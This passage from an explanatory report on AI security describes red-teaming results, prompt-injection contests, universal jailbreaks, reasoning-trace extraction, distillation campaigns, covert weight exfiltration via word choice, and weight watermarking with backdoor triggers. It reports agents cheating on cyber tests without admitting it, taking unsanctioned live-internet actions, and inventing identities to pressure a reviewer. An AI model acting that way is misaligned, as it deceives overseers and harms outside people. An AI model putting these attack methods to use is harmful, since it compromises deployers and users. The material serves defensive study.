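Testers tend to write many versions of the same idea. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together. The firm then learns only as much as it would from 30 attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

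An average success rate can also hide large differences between requests. A 1% rate could mean that every harmful request works one time in 100, or that one request in 100 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, most attackers could try 500 times and get nothing, while someone who wanted the one unprotected answer would get it on the first try. The firm should therefore look at the results for each forbidden outcome separately.

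Attackers can also use a partial answer to revise their next prompt, or try an attack that worked on another company's model. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and its success rate may be close to 100%. The 1% bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the testers' 300.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

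Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how much it matters to adapt attacks to the defence being tested. They examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had generally used old lists of attacks, or general-purpose attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with a method they thought would suit it. One method used gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights and show how a small change to the prompt would affect the answer. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third kept the most successful prompts and had a language model write variations on them. The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 participants.

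| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
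| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Failed in every case |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different ones. They also put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. The results therefore give little indication of how much a real attacker would have to spend. A filter that fails in this experiment could still stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

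On a selected set of cases, the contest participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison slightly favors the participants, since it combines the efforts of many people against those of one program. But the firm also faces many attackers, so it shouldn't rely on software alone.

### What large crowds of attackers found

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people win money for breaking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools such as databases and online shops, all of them simulated. Participants tried to get the agents to break the rules set for each of 44 scenarios.

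They succeeded over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and at least one attack worked on every model for every target behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Participants chose their own targets, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the hospital should worry at least as much about the documents its model reads as about the people who type to it.

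The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single attack produced violations for 20–60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure was nearly 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates are much higher than an attacker starting from nothing could expect. The rates are a fair guide to what happens once working attacks circulate.

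A later contest tested only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

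Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. Anyone comparing two companies' figures should first check what each counted as an attempt.

The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could see the whole conversation before the agent read their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

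The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants as a group didn't become noticeably better or worse over time. The attempts still can't be treated as independent, because a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another.

### Results from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets around a model's safety rules for many different requests. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's summary of AISI's first trends report. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk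 by the head of AISI's red team, gives a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. AISI had still broken the safeguards of every system it tested.

In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That much expert time is an obstacle for most people, but perhaps not a lasting one, because in February AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

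FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested how well four leading models withstand attacks that are already public. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber weapons.

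| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

If the 1,500 attacks had been independent, the two zeros would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the success rate of attacks of this kind. But many of the attacks must have shared techniques, and the sample contained only attacks that were already public. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure. The failures are easier to interpret, because almost anyone can afford $58.

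By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for newer models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 independent attempts.

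The gaps between models were wider for hidden instructions. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also does private testing for some of the companies it grades. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its model came last on this one, which is some reassurance that the company's involvement didn't tilt the results in its favor.

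One penetration test used AI models to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

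Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. No security staff were watching the network, one of Windows' password protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. The result doesn't show that an AI model could take the firm's weights from a well-guarded network. But at these prices, both a mid-sized firm and the people who want to steal from it could afford to run this sort of test every month.

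### How a test can mislead

Fixed test sets become less informative over time because developers train their models on known attacks. A good score may only mean that the model was trained on the test's attacks, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests, leaving little room to measure further improvement. Contests also supply new attacks. Gray Swan relaunched its own in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

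Rankings can go out of date quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, but the newer Gemini 4 Argon did best against hidden instructions in December. A hospital choosing a model should look for results on the exact version it will use.

Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a grading model correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, or about 20. That gives a total of 29 reported successes, nearly three times the true number. Missed successes make the deployed model look safer than it is. If the grader misses one success in five, 300 attempts with no reported success give an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 1.2%, not 1%.

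An attack can fool the grader as well as the model, since both are usually language models. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary software wherever possible to check what the agent had done, and a language model to score its final answer. The firm could do the same and also have people read a random sample of the attacks graded as failures, because hand-checking only the graded successes won't reveal successful attacks that the grader missed.

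The model may also recognise that it's in a test. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was. If a model refuses more often in what looks like a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low, though AISI's finding doesn't establish that agents behave better when they know who is testing them. The firm can reduce this risk by making its tests look like real traffic, with ordinary documents, typing errors and dull requests mixed in.

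AI agents that carry out attacks can also mislead the firm by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cyber tests in which five models broke the rules in 7.8–14.1% of runs, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking the system that ran the test. The true rates may be higher, because an automated monitor may have missed some cases. If the firm uses an AI agent for a penetration test, someone should check that the agent reached the weights by a route a thief could take. Asking the agent isn't enough, because the tested models didn't reliably report breaking the rules.

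### Tests that reach the real world

A test can also do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in July 2026 with seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

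In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic, stopped all the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

Mistakes in the set-up probably contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

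AISI's experience was not isolated, as OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation earlier that month. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, it had tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

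The firm can apply the same lessons on a smaller scale when it tests the hospital's model. It should use invented patients and a fake email server, so that if a tester's hidden instruction to email a patient's record works, no real record is sent. It should also block every outside connection that the test doesn't need and have someone watching who can stop the run.

### Repairing what the testers find

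Testing a model protects it only if the firm then repairs the weaknesses found. Until it does, the model is as easy to attack as it was before the test, and the firm also has a list of working attacks that somebody could steal.

Developers use test results to fix their models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, to find weaknesses so that the company could fix them before wider release. The Star reports that AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its models.

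The quickest repair is often to train the model or its filter on the attacks that worked, but MetaSecAlign's results show that this protection can be narrow. A sturdier repair limits the damage a successful attack can do. If the hospital's model has no permission to send email, a hidden instruction can't make it email a patient's record, however well the attacker words it. If a penetration tester managed to edit the key policy, the firm can require a second person's approval for such edits and have the tester try again.

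Test results also help the firm decide which repair to pay for. If the model often fails on its own but the filters catch nearly everything, adding filters to the hospital's copy is more urgent than adding more to the cloud service. If most successful attacks produce the same forbidden outcome, retraining the whole model may waste money.

Each repair then has to reach every copy of the model. The firm can update its cloud servers in an afternoon, but the hospital may want to test a new version for weeks before letting doctors use it. The firm could force the update by removing the old version from its KMS's approved list, but the removal would take effect only when the hospital's server next restarted. Until then, the hospital would be running a model with a known flaw.

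## Copying a model through its answers

A customer can copy some of a model's valuable abilities using only permitted answers. Each answer reveals a little of what the model can do, and neither encryption nor a sound TEE can hide an answer from the customer who paid for it.

Some attackers use a model's answers to calculate its weights, though so far they have recovered only a small part of any large language model this way. Distillation, which copies a model's abilities rather than its weights, is now done on an industrial scale.

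### Calculating the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack that recovered exact parameters from commercial language models. The attack targeted the last layer. The earlier layers reduce the text to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

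The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. A model of the firm's size might compute scores for all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary from a hidden state of just 8,192 numbers, as LLaMA 65B does. An attacker who collects the scores for many random prompts will find that the first 8,192 sets each add something new, while every later set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets is the size of the hidden state. The same calculation recovers the matrix, apart from a transformation that the attacker can't determine from the answers.

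Commercial APIs didn't return every token's score, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. An attacker can add a bias large enough to push an unlikely token into that top group, then subtract it to work out the token's original score relative to the others. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the full list of relative scores.

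Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the whole last layer of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

In a 70-billion-parameter model with LLaMA 65B's dimensions, the last layer would hold about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. A thief couldn't run the model with that layer alone, though a competitor might like to know the model's size. The rest is much harder to recover. Cohen describes attacks that rebuild whole neural networks, some using only the predicted labels, in *Security researchers develop first-ever functional defense against cyberattacks on AI models*. But these attacks rely on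 the network using a simple activation function called ReLU. Carlini and colleagues explain that such methods don't scale to commercial language models, which are far larger, use attention and other activation functions, take tokens as inputs and return numbers with limited precision.

### Training another model on the answers

Distillation avoids these obstacles because it needs only text. The attacker trains a "student" model on the target model's answers to many prompts. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so the attacker still needs a decent model to start from. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker obtains and how much computing power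 is available for training.

Attackers particularly want the reasoning that many models write before their final answer, which providers usually hide or summarise. To test how much this reasoning helps, OpenAI trained one student model on a model's exact reasoning and another on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Hiding the reasoning may slow down someone copying the model, but the visible answers are still useful training material.

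The student may not learn to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that skills learned from harmless coding answers may also help with cyberattacks. The distiller can release the student without the original model's filters.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the campaigns described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were larger.

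| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
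| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer, according to Anthropic. Another company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Forwarded requests are probably harder to detect than a distiller's own prompts, because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes.

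OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign in September. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It traced related activity to over 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

In one method, the people behind the campaign took a passage of encrypted reasoning, pasted it into a different chat and told the model there to write it out in readable form. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the encryption. The method resembles the attack on a key policy, in which the KMS decrypts the data key for someone who shouldn't have it.

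In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, independent researchers showed that a similar method worked. Tom's Hardware describes the paper in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The researchers gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They tested the attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and could no longer carry them out after the companies acknowledged their report.

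### Evidence and replies

The researchers' test confirms the method but doesn't identify who used it. For its February accusations, Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata, other technical traces and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims without Anthropic's logs.

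OpenAI attributes a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for this. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the extraction attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies in September of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This gives the AI companies' claims some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on those companies' logs.

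Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China's government rejects the American claims and has threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to "contain" Chinese AI. *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (Computer Weekly) notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a political interest in the matter.

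None of this contradicts the logs, but an independent audit would make the accusations more convincing.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

The firm can stop its API from returning token probabilities and accepting biases. This is a good defence against the attack on the last layer, which depends on recovering the scores. Removing only the probabilities may not be enough, because Carlini and colleagues also developed a version that needs just the bias. Some honest customers would no longer be able to use probabilities to judge how confident the model is or to choose between a fixed set of labels. These changes also don't prevent distillation, which can be done with the text alone.

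Providers have therefore focused on protecting models' reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the API encrypts the original. But Anthropic says a user could edit the conversation text before an encrypted passage and get Claude to decrypt and print that passage. New API accounts can no longer make such edits with some recent models. Anthropic also stops older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning.

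OpenAI tested its new safeguards with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, and the contests in the previous section suggest that human attackers may find others.

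These restrictions can also inconvenience honest developers. An application that corrects or removes earlier messages to keep a conversation short may stop working, and developers have had to adapt some software to Anthropic's new rule, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

### Rate limits and identity checks

A limit on each account can stop a lone customer from collecting millions of answers. If the firm allows each account 1,000 answers a day, one account would need nearly three years to collect a million, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could do it in a day.

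The disclosed campaigns used this approach. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February come to about 670 per account. Alibaba's campaign made roughly 860 requests per account per day at its peak, and the users in OpenAI's July figures averaged only four requests over two days. A rate limit low enough to stop these campaigns would also block many honest businesses. The firm could give large customers higher limits, but an attacker who stole one of their API keys would get the higher limit too.

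Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it suspects they are reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a separate figure for how much copying these checks prevented.

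Distillers often get around the checks by using stolen API keys that belong to real companies. They can also set up a business that looks legitimate. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. The checks also require honest users to hand over personal documents and wait for approval, and a few will be rejected by mistake.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

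The firm can also look for accounts that belong together. Each request may look harmless, but hundreds of accounts may share a payment method, send requests at the same times or submit tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic combines these signals with classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning. It tries to trace a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

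In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that newer methods had cut the data harvested by 90–99%. The figure combines the effects of protecting the reasoning, blocking extraction attempts and restricting accounts, so it doesn't show how well detection works alone. It also comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which could have missed some extraction.

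Some distillers may simply have switched to less protected models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's well-protected Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifiers, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 of every million honest requests could fail. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive but can also penalize honest customers who trigger the filter. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of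 tokens of traffic from malicious networks. A smaller firm might find it harder to give up that much business.

Monitoring of this kind doesn't stop a distiller from buying other people's conversations with the model. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. Some output watermarks remain detectable in a model trained on marked answers, so they could help reveal this kind of copying afterwards.

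The hospital could also distil its own copy of the model without the firm noticing. The firm can forbid this in the contract and build a limit into the software, but the hospital controls the machine and can keep every answer.

### Smuggling the weights out in ordinary answers

An intruder who has taken over one of the firm's servers could use the answers to steal the weights themselves. The server has to send data to customers, so the intruder could hide pieces of the weights file in that data and have an accomplice collect them through an ordinary account.

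The cap on outgoing traffic that RAND's experts argued over would slow this. If the firm lets only 1 GB a day leave its servers, enough for about 170,000 answers of a thousand words, sending 140 GB takes at least 140 days. The intruder could cut this to 35 GB and 35 days by first compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which usually makes the model only slightly worse. The limit has to apply to all the servers together and be enforced on equipment that the intruder doesn't control. It may delay honest customers on a busy day.

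The firm could block answers that contain long strings of numbers or look unlike normal text, but an intruder can hide data in ordinary sentences. If "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point in an answer, the intruder's software can pick "big" to send a 0 or "large" to send a 1, and the accomplice reads the bits from the word choices. Text can hide much less data than its own size, so this would take longer than sending the file openly, but it would be harder to notice.

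*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect these choices. Software generates the apparent randomness in a language model's choice of tokens from a number called a seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should nearly always produce the same tokens.

1. The firm's server generates an answer using a seed that the intruder can't choose.
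2. A separate, isolated server receives the prompt, the seed and the answer, and runs the same model.
3. For each token, this second server checks whether the seed should have led to that choice. If it pointed to "big" and the answer contains "large", the token looks suspicious.
4. The firm investigates when the answers differ from the expected ones too much to be explained by normal variation.

Some variation is normal because GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, which may change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation to estimate how likely an honest server would be to pick each token. An intruder can still hide data in the near ties, but these are rare.

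In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. On the same assumptions, the firm's 140 days would become 28,000, or about 77 years, and the 35 days for the compressed file would become about 19 years. The firm would have to measure its own model before relying on these figures.

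The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 1% while its introduction gives 0.01%. Per million checks, the first figure would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, a large difference for the staff who had to investigate them.

Checking an answer takes less work than generating it, because the second server can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically 3 to 10 times faster, so checking every answer might take a tenth to a third of the computing power needed to generate them. The check can also reveal bugs or an operator who secretly runs a cheaper model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related test that could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 300 tokens.

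The check can't detect distillation, because a distiller collects the answers that the model should give. It also misses an intruder who sends the weights over a different connection. Since the second server needs the weights to run the check, the firm has to protect another complete copy of the model.

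## Marking the weights to prove a copy is stolen

Suppose a year after a break-in, the firm finds a model on sale that looks like its own. If the firm can get the file and the thief hasn't changed it, comparing hashes will prove it's a copy. But even a little fine-tuning changes the hash completely, and a thief who runs the model behind an API never has to release the file. The hash also can't show where the model leaked from, because the hospital's copy and the cloud copy hold the same weights.

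A weight watermark, unlike most marks on generated text, can help in all of these cases.

### A message written into the parameters

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues wrote a 256-bit message into the weights of an image classifier. The owner of a model marked this way needs a secret key, which is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message.

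1. The owner picks one layer of the network and averages its weights across the layer's filters, which leaves a shorter list (576 numbers in the main test).
2. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the matching number in one row of the key and adds up the products. A negative total means 0, and anything else means 1.
3. To write the message, the owner adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. The penalty grows when bits come out wrong, so training looks for weights that both classify images well and spell out the message.

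For example, the list (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and the key row (1, 2, −1) give a total of 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, which reads as 0. If the message has a 1 in that position, training might change the list to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which gives 0.3 and reads as 1.

Embedding the mark while training the classifier did not measurably reduce its accuracy. It got 7.97% of test images wrong with the mark and 8.04% without it. Embedding the mark by changing the weights of an already trained network had raised the error rate to 10.57% by the time every bit of the mark was correct.

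A thief can try to scramble the message by reordering the network's internal parts. The model's answers stay the same if the thief reorders the neighbouring layers to match. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark designed to survive this. It uses a combination of the model's attention weights that stays the same under such reordering. The owner adjusts some rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that a secret reshuffling of those rows, multiplied by the attention combination, gives nearly zero. To read the mark, the owner checks whether the secret reshuffling gives results closer to zero than random reshufflings do. The method needs no retraining, but the owner must have the suspect model's weights.

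*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark in a model's intermediate results. The researchers take a fact that the model can already state, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and edit the model so that its internal representation of "Paris" points in one of two secret directions, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The model's answer stays the same. Each fact carries one bit, and the researchers embedded up to 1,024 bits. They reason that a thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge will also keep the mark. An owner can read the mark through an API only if the API returns scores for certain tokens. A thief can withhold those scores, just as the firm might to protect its own last layer.

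### Secret triggers checked through an API

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor to identify a model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only with certain inputs.

1. The owner collects trigger images and gives each a random label. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract pictures, one of which they labelled "automobile".
2. The owner trains the model on ordinary images with a few triggers mixed into each batch.
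3. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels. This fixes the choice without revealing it.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the triggers and counts how many of the secret labels it returns.

The marked models returned every secret label. Unmarked models matched 7.0% of them when there were ten possible labels and 1.0% when there were a hundred. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than half a percentage point.

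Testing a suspected copy can expose the triggers, and a thief who learns them can train the model to respond to them normally. The owner can prepare several sets of triggers and reveal one at a time, but embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy. Adi and colleagues also outline a cryptographic protocol that proves ownership without revealing the triggers.

An early method for language models, Instructional Fingerprinting, trained the model to give fixed answers to secret instructions. The instructions looked odd, so a thief's filter could catch them. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) measured their oddness by perplexity, using Llama 3. Two sets of ordinary instructions had average scores of 48 and 166, compared with 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting's instructions.

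With EverTracer, the owner trains the model to memorise 100 ordinary news texts, so no odd prompts are needed. A model that has memorised a text usually assigns a higher probability to the exact wording than to slightly reworded versions. The owner measures this difference and compares it with that of a reference model trained on similar texts but not these. In tests on four unaltered models, the method recognised 97–100% of the memorised texts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of others. But this method, too, only works if the API returns probabilities.

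SimPrint, the method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), reads the mark using only the text of the model's answers. It uses 192 ordinary questions that each have two acceptable answers, and a secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. The original model already gives the desired answer to about half of the questions, and a small edit to one layer changes its answers to the rest. The 192 bits make up 24 bytes, which encode an 8-byte message that can be recovered even if up to 8 of the 24 bytes are wrong, or up to 16 are missing. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.02.

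*ForgetMark* (2026) presents yet another approach, which identifies a model by things it has been made to forget.

### Recognising a model nobody marked

If a firm released its model without marking it, the model's own traits can still serve as a fingerprint. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds, including patterns in the weights or intermediate results, typical answers to a set of questions, and unusual reactions to specially designed prompts.

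Only the last two can work through an ordinary API, and both have problems. One method, TRAP, adds a computed ending to a prompt to get a recognisable response from one particular model. According to *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), it misses copies that someone has fine-tuned or compressed. Ordinary questions can falsely match unrelated models, which have learned the same public facts and often give the same answers. The paper's own method restricts the suspect to a fixed set of answers and uses measurements of the protected model to choose the questions.

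*SIF* (2026) deals with models that handle both images and text. It shows that a thief can easily detect the strange inputs or answers in earlier methods, and proposes more natural ones. Each takes about six minutes to compute on an H100, but the owner can reuse it.

A fingerprint found in the model this way is the same in every copy, so it can't show whether the hospital's copy or the cloud copy leaked. It could also mislead if the firm had built its model on an open one such as Llama, because another company's model built on the same one might share many of its traits without being stolen.

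### How many matches are enough

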